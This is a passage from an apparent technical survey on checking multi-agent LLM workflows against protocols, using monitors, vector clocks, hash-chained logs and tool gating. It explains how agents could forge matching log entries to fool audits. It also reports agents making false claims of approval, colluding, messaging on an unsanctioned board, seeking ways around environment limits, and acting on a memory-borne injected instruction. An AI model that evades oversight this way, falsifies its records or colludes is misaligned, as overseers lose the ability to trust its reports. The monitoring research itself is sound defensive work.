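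Other methods estimate what is missing. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* gives the example of a Mars rover that is due to receive a message from ground control every 30 minutes. While the rover drives itself, the next message is a routine ping with probability 0.9, an order to go at full speed with 0.05, an order to stop with 0.03, or an order to slow down with 0.02. If no message arrives, the monitor treats one as lost and keeps all four possibilities, weighted by these probabilities. A later message can rule some of them out. Ground control sends "keep" only after one of the three orders, so if "keep" comes next, the lost message wasn't a ping. Comparing what other rovers received in the same period can also help.

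The rover can detect missing messages because they are due on a schedule. Agents usually have no message schedule, so an auditor would need sequence numbers to find the gaps.

Such estimates depend heavily on the loss rate. As an illustration, suppose Committer merges without clearance in one scan run out of 1,000, and each record has an independent 1% chance of going missing. The nine surviving records of the suspect run are equally likely whether Committer merged early or its logger dropped ?clear, so only the two causes matter:

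- early merge: 0.001
- proper run with ?clear missing: 0.999 × 0.01 ≈ 0.010

The chance of a real violation is then about 9%. If only one record in 10,000 goes missing, the chance rises to about 91%. Few deployers will know their loss rate that precisely, and losses are probably not independent, since an overloaded logger may drop many records at once. The calculation also doesn't account for an agent or owner that leaves records out on purpose. A probability can help an auditor decide which sessions to investigate first, but it is weak grounds for accusing an agent.

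There has been little research on combining these methods with separate logs. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions*, from August 2026, reports no known work that handles both gaps and distributed monitoring. For a finite protocol and finished logs, the skipping search can determine whether any allowed run fits, but not how likely that run is.

### The suspect run under five assumptions

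In the suspect run, Planner, Tester and Security have logs from the scan branch, and Committer's log is ?pass !merged. The verdict changes with the assumption about loss:

| Assumption | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| All logs are complete | violation | no interleaving is a run of version 1 |
| Any log may stop early | violation | ?pass !merged does not begin Committer's scan-branch log |
| Any record may be missing | inconclusive | Committer may have received clear without logging it |
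| Committer's log is absent | inconclusive | the other three logs fit a scan run, but Committer may still have merged early |
| Planner's log is absent | violation | Security's log fits only scan, and Committer's fits only skip |

Allowing logs to start late doesn't make the run fit the protocol either, because ?pass and !merged would still be consecutive events in Committer's log. It would matter if Committer's log had lost its first record too and contained only !merged, which fits both branches.

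The result is the same if Tester's or Security's log is missing instead of Planner's, because the remaining logs still conflict about the branch. Only Committer's log is essential, so an auditor with limited time or legal power should ask for it first. The auditor can identify the essential log before seeing any logs by deleting each agent from the protocol in turn.

The auditor should state the assumption about missing records beside every verdict. "Violation, even if any log stopped early" is a much stronger finding than "violation, if the logs are complete", and a bare "fail" doesn't distinguish them. It makes sense to begin with the most generous assumption, because if the result is a violation, no narrower assumption will change it and the auditor can stop.

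If the result is inconclusive, the next step is to find the record that would settle it. The nearest allowed run usually identifies this record. For the suspect run it is ?clear, and the auditor can look for other evidence of whether that event happened before the merge:

- *Committer's sequence numbers.* If ?pass is number 31 and !merged is number 32, the logger dropped nothing between them, and the run is a violation. If !merged is number 33, the auditor has to check whether number 32 belongs to another session before concluding that a record is missing.
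- *The clock on the merged message.* If messages carry vector clocks, Security's entry in this one is 2 if Committer had received clear and 0 if it hadn't. A Lamport clock would also do, because merged carries 5 in the suspect run and would carry at least 6 after a receipt of clear.
- *The model's input.* If the deployer saved the text that Committer's model received when it decided to merge, the auditor can check whether the clearance was in it.

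Planner receives the merged message, so its log may contain the clock value. If it does, the auditor can settle both inconclusive rows of the table without any record from Committer.

Deployers can make such cases rarer by starting each agent's sequence numbers from 1 in every session and ending each log with a closing record that gives the total number of records. A checker can then recognize a log that starts late by its missing first numbers and one that stops early by its missing closing record.

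## Checking while the agents are running

An auditor who checks finished logs finds violations too late to stop them. For example, if Committer merges without clearance, the code is already in use by the time the auditor finds out. The alternative is to run a small program, called a *monitor*, beside each agent. The monitor compares every message with the agent's projection as the agent sends or receives it, and can raise an alarm about a message that doesn't fit, or block it.

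### A monitor beside each agent

Chen, Bocchi and colleagues first outlined the theory in 2011, in *Asynchronous Distributed Monitoring for Multiparty Session Enforcement*. Their example was a network of ocean sensors and research stations run by different organisations, where nobody could verify all the code in advance. Each agent has a trusted monitor outside its own code, and every message to or from the agent passes through that monitor. When the session starts, the monitor receives the agent's projection of the protocol in the invitation to join.

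From then on, the monitor keeps track of what remains of the projection. In version 2 of the code-merging protocol, this is Committer's part after a scan:

```
Planner?needs-clearance . Tester?pass . Security?clear . Planner!merged . end
```

If Committer tries to send merged after receiving pass but not clear, the monitor drops the message before it reaches Planner. The code may already be merged, because a monitor controls only messages and in version 2 Committer merges the code before reporting the merge. To prevent the merge, the designer has to turn it into a message, such as a request to the code host, and route that message through the monitor.

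A monitor can't fix the problem with version 1. Bocchi and colleagues, who developed the theory further in 2013 and 2017, build monitors only for protocols that they can project, which excludes version 1. A monitor that accepted both of Committer's permitted logs would have accepted the suspect run, because Committer should do ?pass !merged after skip.

Chen and colleagues' monitors allow some changes of order. Committer's monitor would accept clear before pass, although the projection lists pass first, because no receiver can control which of two senders' messages arrives first. It would also accept a message that arrives before Committer has sent one listed earlier. But it would never let Committer send merged before receiving clear, because Committer's decision to send may depend on what it receives.

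Blocking a message can leave the agents stuck. Under Bocchi and colleagues' rules, if the monitor drops an agent's outgoing message, the agent carries on as if it had sent the message. If the monitor drops an incoming message, the receiving agent keeps waiting for an acceptable one. The monitor neither ends the session nor supplies the correct message. If the monitor drops Committer's early merged message and Committer treats its work as finished, Planner will wait forever. A language model can often recover from a mistake if the mistake is reported to it, so a monitor for such agents should return an error to the sender.

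### Safety, transparency and session fidelity

Bocchi and colleagues prove three kinds of guarantee.

*Safety* means that an agent's monitor lets a message through only if the agent's projection allows it. If every agent has a monitor, the agents together satisfy all the projections. This holds whatever program an agent runs, including a language model.

*Transparency* means that if an agent already follows its projection, the other agents can't tell whether it has a monitor. Without this requirement, a monitor could achieve safety by blocking everything.

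If an agent's code has been checked against the projection in advance, the network stays safe without a monitor on that agent. Sikaroudi points out that a language model can't be type-checked in this way. An agent that calls a model from inside a fixed program might still be checkable if the program alone decides which messages to send.

*Session fidelity* means that every step of the whole network, including message delivery, corresponds to a step that the global protocol allows. Safety doesn't guarantee this. Suppose Planner sends needs-clearance, and an attacker on the network changes it to no-clearance. Planner's monitor accepts the send and Committer's monitor accepts the receipt, so both agents satisfy their projections, but no run of version 2 contains both events.

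To prove session fidelity, Bocchi and colleagues assume that every agent has a monitor, that only the participants can see the session identifier, and that the network preserves the contents of messages. Their model also keeps each sent message in a queue until the receiver's side removes it, so the network loses no messages. Two messages of the same session can swap places in the queue only if they have different senders and different receivers. An auditor of finished logs has to match sends with receipts, but the theory assumes that the network makes them match. A2A's push notifications don't meet this assumption, because a server may give up on delivering one.

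None of these results guarantees that the agents finish, because an agent that sends nothing never sends a forbidden message and so counts as safe.

Conditions on data need an extra restriction, which Bocchi and colleagues call *monitorability*. Both the sender and the receiver of a message must have access to every value that the message's condition mentions. An agent has access only to the values in messages it has sent or received, so a condition can compare only values that the same two agents have exchanged. An auditor of version 2 would probably want a rule that Committer must merge the version of the code that Tester tested, but this restriction excludes it. Committer can get the tested version from pass, but Planner, which receives merged, neither sends nor receives pass, so Planner's monitor couldn't check whether the two versions were the same.

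### The Python monitor

Demangeon, Honda and colleagues describe an implementation for the same ocean project in *Practical interruptible conversations*. The monitor turns an agent's projection, written in Scribble, into a finite state machine stored as a lookup table. Every message carries the session identifier, sender, receiver and label, so the monitor can check it with a single lookup and then evaluate any condition on its data. The monitor can run inside the agent's process or in a separate one, but every message must pass through it before taking effect.

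The overhead is small and comes mostly from building the state machine at the start of a session:

| Test | Monitor off | Monitor on |
|---|---|---|
| 10 remote calls | 0.108 s | 0.122 s |
| Protocol with 10 steps in sequence | 0.92 s | 0.95 s |
| Protocol with 1,000 steps in sequence | 80.31 s | 80.53 s |
| Protocol with 10 parallel branches | 0.45 s | 0.49 s |
| Protocol with 1,000 parallel branches | 40.16 s | 41.24 s |

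The largest increase was 13%, or 14 milliseconds in total, for the remote calls. For twelve protocols from research papers and industry, the monitor took between 6 and 20 milliseconds to build the state machine, and it could avoid this delay in later sessions by reusing the machine. These delays are very small compared with the time a call to a language model takes.

Demangeon and colleagues also handled cancelled work. In their example, a user receives a stream of sensor readings and can pause it at any time. Readings already in transit keep arriving after the pause, and a simple monitor would treat each one as a violation. Their extension of Scribble lets the designer mark part of a protocol as interruptible. Each message records which part it belongs to, and the receiver's software discards messages from a part that has ended. Agents need something similar if Planner can cancel a test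 while Tester's result is on its way. An auditor reading the logs later should also know this rule, because a discarded message looks like one that was sent but never received.

### Violations that a monitor can't see

A monitor watches one run from outside, which limits what it can find out about an agent. Bartolo Burlò, Francalanza and Scalas (2021), in *On the Monitorability of Session Types, in Theory and Practice (Extended Version)*, study these limits for two-party conversations with reliable communication and no delay between sending and receiving. They call a monitor *sound* if it flags only programs that violate the protocol, and *complete* if every program that violates the protocol has some run in which the monitor flags it.

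Bartolo Burlò and colleagues prove that their monitors are sound and assign blame correctly. If a program conforms to its type and the monitored run still gets stuck, the other party sent a wrong message. They also prove that no monitor can be both sound and complete for a protocol that involves at least one message.

The proof has two cases. If the protocol requires the agent to send first, a program that never sends anything violates it. The monitor could flag this program only by raising an alarm before seeing any message, and it would then raise the same alarm against a correct program that hadn't sent its message yet. If the agent has to receive first, a faulty program may handle only some of the messages it should accept. It behaves exactly like a correct program on those messages. When it gets a message it can't handle, nothing happens, and the monitor can't distinguish this from a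 program that is busy.

The violations that stay invisible are therefore mostly kinds of silence:

- the agent stops before it has sent everything it should;
- the agent waits for a message when it is its own turn to send;
- the agent can't accept a message that the protocol allows others to send it.

Bartolo Burlò and colleagues prove a weaker form of completeness. If a program violates the protocol and contains no unreachable code, at least one of its monitored runs gets stuck through no fault of the other party. The monitor may not be able to report this. A signal for the end of a session, or a way to detect that a program has crashed, would make some of these failures visible. Timeouts would make the monitor unsound, because it would flag agents that are merely slow. A time limit would also be hard to choose for a language model that may answer in two seconds or work for an hour.

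An agent's silence is much easier to judge after the session ends. A complete log that ends with !test !scan isn't one of Planner's permitted logs, so it fails the check for version 2. The auditor can be sure of this only because the session is over. This is a good reason to keep the later check even when every agent has a monitor.

### Monitors that exchange information

Separate monitors miss the same violations as separate checks of the logs. Bocchi and colleagues' projection rejects the two-deployer protocol because PlannerB has to match PlannerA's choice without being told what it was. Monitors built instead from the lists of permitted logs would allow one pair to deploy v1 and the other v2.

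To catch this, the monitors have to exchange information. They could send each other separate messages, which would work even for agents that never talk to each other. This would add traffic, and a monitor might have to wait for an answer before letting an agent's message through. Research on such decentralised monitors includes a 2015 paper by Mostafa and Bonakdarpour on rules in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events.

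Monitors can avoid sending extra messages by attaching their information to messages that the agents already send. Sen, Vardhan, Agha and Roşu did this in 2004 with a logic called PT-DTL. A rule at one process can refer to the most recent state of another process that the first process could know about through messages, and the monitors attach the values needed to check the rule. This wouldn't help the two deployers, because the information travels only where messages do.

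It wouldn't repair version 1 either. In the suspect run, no chain of messages led from Planner's !scan to Committer's merge, so information attached to messages couldn't have alerted Committer's monitor to the scan before the merge. If the monitor blocked every merge until it received evidence of a clearance or a skip, it would block every legitimate merge in the skip branch, because there Security sends nothing and Planner doesn't contact Committer.

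### Causal Past Logic

*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) adapts PT-DTL to ZipperGen. The agent that owns a choice or loop can base its decision on a *guard*, a formula about the decision's causal past, meaning the events that happened before it in Lamport's sense. The guard determines which branch the workflow takes, so it prevents a wrong step instead of reporting one.

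A guard is built from ordinary conditions on variables, "and", "or" and "not", and four further constructs:

| Construct | Meaning |
|---|---|
| @A.x | the value of variable x at the latest event of agent A in the causal past |
| @A(φ) | φ was true at that event |
| Y φ | φ was true at the current agent's previous event |
| φ S ψ | ψ was true at some point in the current agent's history, and φ has been true at every event after that |

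Bollig's main example is close to the code-merging protocol. A TestRunner and a Security agent review a patch and may update their results later, for example when a further test fails. An Orchestrator sends the Committer a proposal to merge a particular candidate, and the Committer merges only if this guard is true:

```
    @TestRunner.candidate = candidate
and @Security.candidate = candidate
and @TestRunner( (status ≠ failed   and status ≠ pending) S status = passed  )
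and @Security(   (status ≠ critical and status ≠ pending) S status = cleared )
```

The first two lines require both reviews to be of the proposed candidate. Bocchi and colleagues' monitorability condition excludes this kind of comparison, but it works here because the messages include the values. The third line requires that the tests have passed and that there has been no failure or new review since. Each reviewer sets its status to pending when it starts on a new candidate, so an old pass can't count for new code.

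Now suppose the tests pass and the TestRunner reports this to the Committer. A later test fails, and the TestRunner sends an update. While the update is in transit, the merge proposal arrives and the Committer has to decide. Leaving out the message that assigned the work, the TestRunner's events are:

| TestRunner's event | Status | Third line of the guard |
|---|---|---|
| 1. starts on the candidate | pending | false |
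| 2. required tests pass | passed | true |
| 3. sends the report | passed | true |
| 4. a later test fails | failed | false |
| 5. sends the update | failed | false |

The Committer has received the report but not the update, so the latest TestRunner event in its causal past is event 3. If Security has cleared the same candidate, the guard is true and the Committer merges.

The Committer couldn't have had any information about the failed test when it merged. An auditor who sorted all the events by sending time would see the failure before the merge and wrongly conclude that the Committer had ignored it, and more accurate clocks wouldn't prevent this mistake. The merged code may well be broken, which is a reason to revert the merge but not to blame the Committer. If no merge may ever follow a failed test, the protocol needs another exchange, such as a final confirmation from the TestRunner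 that it will start no further tests before the merge.

To evaluate guards, each agent's monitor keeps a vector clock and one row for every other agent. The row holds the truth value of each part of each guard at that agent's latest known event, along with any variables the guards refer to. Every outgoing message carries the clock and all the rows. The receiver compares the message's clock with its own, entry by entry, and copies the corresponding row wherever the message's entry is higher. In the example, the report arrives with a 3 in the TestRunner's entry and a row with the value "true". If the later update overtook the report, the report's older row wouldn't replace the newer one. A row can also reach an agent through intermediaries, even if the content of their messages is unrelated to it.

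To evaluate φ S ψ, the monitor only has to store whether the formula was true at the agent's previous event, not the history of events. The formula is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and the formula was true at that previous event. Bollig proved that the monitor's answer always agrees with the definition of the guard, and checked the proof in Lean. The result holds even if messages aren't delivered in first-in-first-out order.

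If an agent has no event in the causal past, a condition about it counts as false. This rule is safe for "Security's status is cleared", because the Committer won't merge before it has heard from Security. But the rule makes "not (Security's status is critical)" true when Security hasn't reported, so designers should write guards that require evidence of approval.

Bollig measured the cost of the monitor's own work, without encoding or transmitting messages:

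| Guard | Agents | Time per event | Data per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | 4 | 0.05–0.07 ms | 1.2 KB |
| Synthetic, 16 conditions | 2 | 0.14–0.16 ms | 1.1 KB |
| Synthetic, 16 conditions | 32 | 0.21–0.56 ms | 17.0 KB |
| Synthetic, 128 conditions on 128 variables | 8 | 2.0–3.0 ms | 58.0 KB |

The time is negligible for language-model agents. The data grow with the number of agents multiplied by the size of the guards, because every message carries a row for every agent. A large deployment could reduce this by keeping clock entries only for the agents that its guards mention, as PT-DTL already does.

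Language models may be able to write the guards. Bollig gave GPT-6 Astra two short descriptions of a workflow, three times each, and all six finished workflows were correct. In one run, the model first applied S to the wrong agent's history. This mistake is easy to make and the resulting guard looks plausible, but the model found it with tests it had written itself.

An auditor with complete logs can apply the same guard after the run, since the logs determine the vector clocks. The logs would also have to record the status and candidate at each event, which a list of sends and receives doesn't include.

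### Concordat

Sikaroudi's Concordat, from October 2026, controls which tools a language model can use at each point. The developer writes an agent as a Python class and marks each tool with the state in which it is legal and the state that follows. Before each turn, Concordat offers the model only the tools that are legal in the current state. If the model calls another tool anyway, Concordat returns an error before the tool runs. It also turns off parallel tool calls so that it can check each call against the state the previous one left.

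A protocol can reserve some steps for a person. In a refund agent, for instance, the model can propose a refund, but only a human approver can move the session to "refunded". Concordat checks the protocol when the developer defines the class, and rejects it if some state has no path to a final state. It also rejects a new version of an agent that could skip a step of the original, such as a "fast refund" that skips approval.

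Sikaroudi tested Concordat on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, with customers who push back when first asked to confirm. The protocol has two states. The agent can look things up in both, but the tools that change a booking appear only when the customer's latest message contains "yes", "yep" or "yeah".

| Model | Agent | Runs with an unconfirmed change | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | standard | 13 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
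| GPT-4.1 | Concordat | 0 of 50 | 22 of 50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | standard | 29 of 128 | 112 of 128 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 0 of 128 | 105 of 128 |

The Haiku figures combine three rounds, including the one in which 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change still earned full reward. The standard Haiku agent made no unconfirmed changes with cooperative customers, so a developer who tested it only with them would have concluded that the instruction in the prompt was enough.

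Concordat's gate blocks any change without a "yes", and Sikaroudi's measurement uses the same test for a "yes", so the zeros in the table were guaranteed. The test is also crude, since it would accept "yes, but not that one". The better evidence is how often the standard agent broke the rule. Sikaroudi checked this by reading the customer's message before 49 of the changes. In 47 cases the message was clearly not consent, and in the other two the customer had said "go ahead".

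The differences in tasks passed are not statistically significant. Still, Haiku failed some tasks because of how it reacted to the restriction. In 11 of the 13 runs that only the standard agent passed, the Concordat agent ended up transferring an impatient customer to a human. Sikaroudi then switched to GPT-4.1 and added instructions to keep asking for a clear yes. With these changes, the Concordat agent transferred 7 customers and the standard agent 11. Because the model and the instructions changed together, the experiment can't show which was responsible for this result.

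Withholding a tool addresses Committer's early merge more directly than dropping a message does, because it prevents the merge and not just the report of it. However, Concordat governs a single agent, and Sikaroudi leaves the step from a multiparty protocol to future work. The obvious approach would be to use each agent's projection as its Concordat protocol and let incoming messages change the state, as the customer's "yes" does. Committer would then see its merge tool only after receiving either needs-clearance, pass and clear, or no-clearance and pass. Because each agent would still follow only its own part, this would be enough only if the protocol were implementable and the network delivered messages intact.

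### Monitoring, later checks or both

A monitor can block messages only if it controls the agents' connections. Bartolo Burlò and colleagues compare a monitor that forwards every message with one that only receives reports about them. The first can stop a bad message, but it delays valid ones, and the conversation ends if the monitor crashes. The second avoids both problems but can only raise an alarm. A company that runs all the agents can choose either. When agents belong to different companies, each company can monitor its own, but session fidelity requires a trusted monitor for every agent. A company that can't get trusted monitors from its partners will need their logs afterwards.

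Whether to block a message also depends on how much harm a wrong block would do. Wrongly blocking some messages is acceptable if it helps stop unauthorised merges or payments, which are hard to undo, but not if it only helps stop routine status reports. Mislabelling free text does much more harm when a monitor can block messages, because it can interrupt the agents' work, whereas in an audit it leads to an unnecessary investigation. It makes sense to block only messages whose type comes from a structured field, and to raise an alarm about the others.

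Monitoring isn't enough by itself if somebody may have to prove later what happened. An alarm shows that one agent departed from its projection, but the joint check is still necessary if the protocol has implied runs, if some agents have no monitor or if the network may lose messages. Monitors can make that check more reliable, because they have access to each message's label and session identifier and can number the events as they pass. They also have to record the messages they block. Otherwise their logs will contain only conforming messages, and an auditor won't learn that Committer tried to merge without clearance.

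## What a verdict shows about language-model agents

A verdict describes a set of logs. To draw conclusions about the agents, an auditor must assume that the protocol covers every agent and every type of message, that the logs are accurate, and that the agents communicated only through the logged messages. *Evaluating Design Conformance Through Trace Comparison* (2026) treats accuracy as a defining feature of the logs that such checks use. Engineers who wrote every program in a system could often take these assumptions for granted, but each can be false when language models run the agents.

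### Agents that start other agents

Version 1 of the code-merging protocol has four agents, all known in advance. A fixed pipeline or a contract between named companies may work this way, but many newer systems don't. In the systems that *SwarmBench* (2026) tests, an orchestrator creates subagents while it works and gives each its own role, model and tools. During a run, the main agent in *ClawArena-Team* (2026) can also write a program that arranges its subagents in parallel or in stages.

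The failure is easy to see when a log contains a message to an agent the protocol doesn't mention. It is harder to see when the parent agent logs only the finished result, because the logs look as if the parent did the work itself.

Several extensions of session types handle changing membership. Yoshida, Deniélou and colleagues, in *Parameterised Multiparty Session Types*, write one protocol whose number of participants is known only at run time, and can still check programs against it automatically. *Dynamic Multirole Session Types* gives programs an operation that looks up who currently holds a role. Castro-Perez and Yoshida (2023), in *Dynamically Updatable Multiparty Session Protocols*, let participants join a session that is already under way. One of their examples is dynamic task delegation, which earlier theories of session types couldn't represent.

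These theories are for writing correct programs. Auditing finished logs is easier because the number of agents is already known. Suppose Security may split a scan among k scanners. It sends each scanner part of the code and sends clear only after receiving k reports. If the records show that Security created three scanners, the auditor sets k to 3 and has an ordinary protocol with seven agents.

The value of k has to come from records of agent creation, not from the number of logs received. If the third scanner's log is missing, an auditor who counts logs would set k to 2 and might dismiss Security's message to that scanner as part of another session. The check could then pass a run in which Security cleared the code after only two reports. The simplest remedy is to log each creation as a message from parent to child that contains the child's name and the session identifier.

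The joint search also takes more computation for large teams, but the auditor may not need it here. Each scanner exchanges messages only with Security, which makes this part of the protocol implementable, so checking each log separately and matching the messages is enough.

When the main agent writes its own workflow, conformance shows only that the subagents followed it, and the workflow may leave out the security scan. The deployer therefore needs some fixed requirements, such as "no merge without a clearance or an authorised skip", and the auditor should check the workflow against them before checking the logs against the workflow.

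### Message types and false content

The assumption of a finite list of message types holds if software chooses the type, but usually fails if agents write free text. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a testing tool in which a language model reads all the collected sessions, writes a shared list of activities, and labels each turn with one of them. This suits the tool's purpose of discovering how an agent works. An auditor shouldn't build the list from the logs under review, because a message that the protocol doesn't include could get its own label and look normal. Taking the labels from the protocol and adding one called "other" is safer. If many messages end up in "other", the protocol no longer describes what the agents do.

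A message can have the correct label but make a false claim. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked in separate containers for different people or organisations. In one negotiation, an agent reported "Approved and filed", but the lead agent found no approval record where it should have been. A check of message order would accept that report, just as it would accept a pass from a Tester that had run no tests.

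The other agents are unlikely to catch such a message. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents sometimes repeated calculations, but never returned to a source to check another agent's factual claim unless the scenario required it. A designer who wants a pass message to be reliable should therefore have the test software produce it, or require a test report that the code host can verify before merging.

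The check can detect some failures of judgement if the protocol has suitable message types. In one of the release tasks, a security agent marked a malicious package BLOCK and the release engineer shipped it anyway. If the protocol forbade shipping after a block message, the check would report this as a violation.

### Who writes the log

An agent can falsify its log by omitting an event or inventing one when it writes the record, or by changing the record later. Wang and colleagues, in their survey of provenance, treat how a record came about and how well it is protected against changes as separate properties. Protecting a log doesn't help if its contents were false from the start, so it matters who writes it:

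| Writer | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The language model, for example through a logging tool | can explain why it acted | can forget, misdescribe or invent events |
| The software around the model | records every message that passes through it, whatever the model intends | misses other routes; the owner can edit the log, and so can an agent with access to the file |
| A message broker | sees both ends and has one order for all messages | can't tell when a model read a message; every company has to trust the operator |

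An auditor should prefer the second or third kind. Either adds little overhead. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that the surrounding software write a protected record whenever information moves into or out of the model's working state, and cites a measured overhead of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event for one such log.

These records use a *hash chain*. A hash function H turns any data into a short fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find different data with the same fingerprint. Each record's hash also covers the hash before it:

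hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁, recordₖ)

Changing record 7 changes h₇ and every hash after it. But the log's owner can recalculate all of them, so the chain is useful only if somebody else holds one of the later hashes. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) stores hashes on a blockchain at intervals. Agents could also attach their latest hash to every message they send.

In the suspect run, where Committer merged without having received clear, the merged message would then carry a fingerprint of everything in Committer's log up to that point, and Planner would keep a copy of that fingerprint. If Committer later inserted ?clear before the merge, its log would no longer match Planner's copy. Planner could also use the copy to detect whether Committer had cut records off the end of its log, which a chain can't show by itself. But if Committer never recorded an event, its chain would still be valid.

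A digital signature shows that whoever holds a particular key approved a message. If Committer's log contains a clear message with Security's signature, Committer didn't invent it, though it may have arrived after the merge. A signed acknowledgement from the receiver proves that the message arrived. The keys have to be in software that the language model can't control, or the agent could sign any message.

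*Agent Flight Recorder* describes a draft internet standard for agent logs with hash chains and optional signatures. The European Union's AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk systems but doesn't require cryptographic protection against tampering, so an auditor can't assume that a legally compliant log has it.

The auditor can also compare the two ends of each message. If Security's log has !clear and Committer's has no ?clear, then one log is wrong, a record is missing, or the message never arrived. This comparison makes it hard for one agent to lie alone about a message, but two agents can defeat it by telling the same lie. After the early merge, Security could add !clear to its log and Committer could add ?clear before !merged. Both could sign the invented message, and their logs would match each other and the protocol. They could also delete a real exchange from both logs.

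Only evidence that neither of them controls, such as a broker's log or the hash that Planner kept, can expose this. Even that evidence fails if they agree on the lie before the merge, because Committer can then record the false receipt in time. The forgery is then hardly different from a real "clear" message about a scan that Security never carried out, and comparing logs cannot detect that.

Logs from two agents that belong to the same company or run on the same model are weaker evidence than logs from two independent agents. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' simulated markets, some models colluded as buyers in almost every market when their prompts encouraged it, but none did otherwise. Those agents colluded over trades rather than logs, so this is only a hint about how they would behave under audit.

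An auditor should also be slow to conclude that an agent lied. Shekkizhar and colleagues compared agents' claims with records of their actions and found that gaps in the records could make honest claims look fabricated.

### Influence outside the logged messages

The assumption that agents communicate only through logged messages is probably the hardest to guarantee. One agent can write a file that another reads, and both can read the same ticket or web page. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board.

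An agent's memory can also let one session influence another. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a possible case in which an agent reads a web page that contains a hidden instruction. The page is so long that the software shortens the conversation (*compaction*), which drops one of the user's constraints. The agent then saves some of the page's content to memory, and in a later session it retrieves that content and takes a prohibited action. An auditor who sorted the logs by session would see the prohibited action but not where it came from.

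Hidden communication doesn't change whether the logged messages fit the protocol, but it can weaken the explanation for what an agent did. In the suspect run, vector clocks show that Committer could not have learned of Planner's scan request through any chain of logged messages. If both agents could read the same project board, Committer might have learned of the request there, and the design of version 1 would be a weaker excuse for its behavior.

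Agents may be communicating outside the logs if one acts on a fact it had no logged way of learning, or if several keep making matching choices without exchanging logged messages. Deployers can reduce unlogged communication by recording writes and reads of shared files as sends and receives, and by routing all network traffic through software that logs it. Neither measure is complete, since Shekkizhar and colleagues saw agents look for ways around the limits of their environment when they had no legitimate way to reach their goal.

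### Which known failures an order check could see

MAST, a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems, gives a rough idea of how much an order check would miss. Researchers at UC Berkeley published it in 2025. They drew on more than 1,600 traces and identified 14 failure modes. Assuming a reasonably detailed protocol, the modes divide like this:

| Visible to an order check? | Failure modes |
|---|---|
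| Usually | repeating steps; restarting the conversation; not recognising when to stop; stopping too early; acting outside the assigned role |
| Only if the protocol has a message that reveals it | disobeying the task's requirements; losing the conversation history; skipping or not finishing verification; ignoring another agent's input |
| Rarely or never | verifying incorrectly; withholding information; failing to ask for clarification; drifting off the task; acting against one's own reasoning |

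For example, if Tester stops too early, its log has no `!pass`. In version 2, the scan has its own messages, so skipped verification is visible in the logs, but an incorrect scan is not visible because Security still sends `clear`.

An order check would usually detect five of the 14 modes, but the share of failures it would catch may differ from five in 14 because some modes are much more common than others. The modes it detects may also be less important. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to runs of its own investigation agents. With Gemini-3-Flash, repeated steps, which an order check would detect, appeared in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones, so they were a weak predictor of failure. Incorrect verification, which an order check would miss, appeared in 66% of failed runs and only 14% of successful ones.

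Agents from different companies can also fail by disclosing too much. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' scenarios, a customer's agent and a vendor's agent negotiated compensation for a service failure. They filed matching settlements of $24,000 and passed all ten outcome checks, but the vendor's agent had disclosed confidential information about the cause. A check of message types and order could have missed the disclosure.

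### Right answers from the wrong procedure

An order check is still worth running, because agents often get the right result without following the procedure. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, measured this for single agents that use tools. Their rules are written in a temporal logic with variables, so a rule can require, for instance, that every search eventually leads to a citation. A program checks the agent's trace against each rule and calculates a score:

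compliance = 1 − (weight of the broken rules) / (weight of all the rules)

No language model acts as a judge. The benchmark has 12 kinds of procedure at five levels of difficulty, which require between 2 and 50 tool calls. The tools have names like `tool_a` and do simple arithmetic, so an agent can't rely on knowledge of the subject. Elkoussy and Perez ran each of seven models 360 times without any enforcement:

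| Model | Correct answers | Checks of overall order passed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 98.9% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.4% | 15.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 82.8% | 45.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.6% | 11.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 50.8% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 43.3% | 68.6% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 32.5% | 11.1% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly always gave the right answer but almost never called its tools in the required order. Qwen3-Next-80B followed the order best but got most answers wrong. Most models were much better at choosing the right tools and calling them the right number of times than at calling them in order.

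Elkoussy and Perez suggest that models take shortcuts when the full procedure is laborious, such as making several calls at once instead of one after another. Some of these shortcuts may be harmless. If two calls don't depend on each other, a rule requiring them to happen in order is unnecessarily strict, so the low scores don't necessarily mean that the models did anything dangerous.

Many violations were easy to correct. In one setting, the software blocked a wrong call and warned the model, but let the call through if the model repeated it. Compliance rose for five of the seven models, and Gemma-4-31B's average score rose from 0.789 to 0.961. A stricter setting ended the run after three violations of the same rule. It was the worst of the three settings for four models because they had no chance to recover.

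A second experiment is relevant to hidden channels. Elkoussy and Perez asked models to find functions and classes in code repositories, then checked whether every name, path and number in the answer had appeared in some tool's output. The same check could show that an agent had learned something outside its logged messages. But models also know things from training, and at most 4.1% of answers were both correct and fully supported by tool output for any combination of model and prompt. Most alarms from this check would therefore probably have causes other than hidden communication.

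All of these results concern one agent with one trace. They show that a local check would find many errors, but not how often several agents produce logs that each pass such a check but together violate the protocol. Elkoussy and Perez have no rules for coordination between agents, and they leave open whether the numbers would hold for real tools, which can fail or return ambiguous results.

### The missing test of joint conformance

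As of December 2026, there appears to be no published test of joint conformance on separate logs from independently run language-model agents. Several studies come close:

- *EAIR* (2026) had an auditing agent inspect 100 of the MAST traces. Each trace was already a single ordered record of all the speakers, so there were no separate logs to reconcile.
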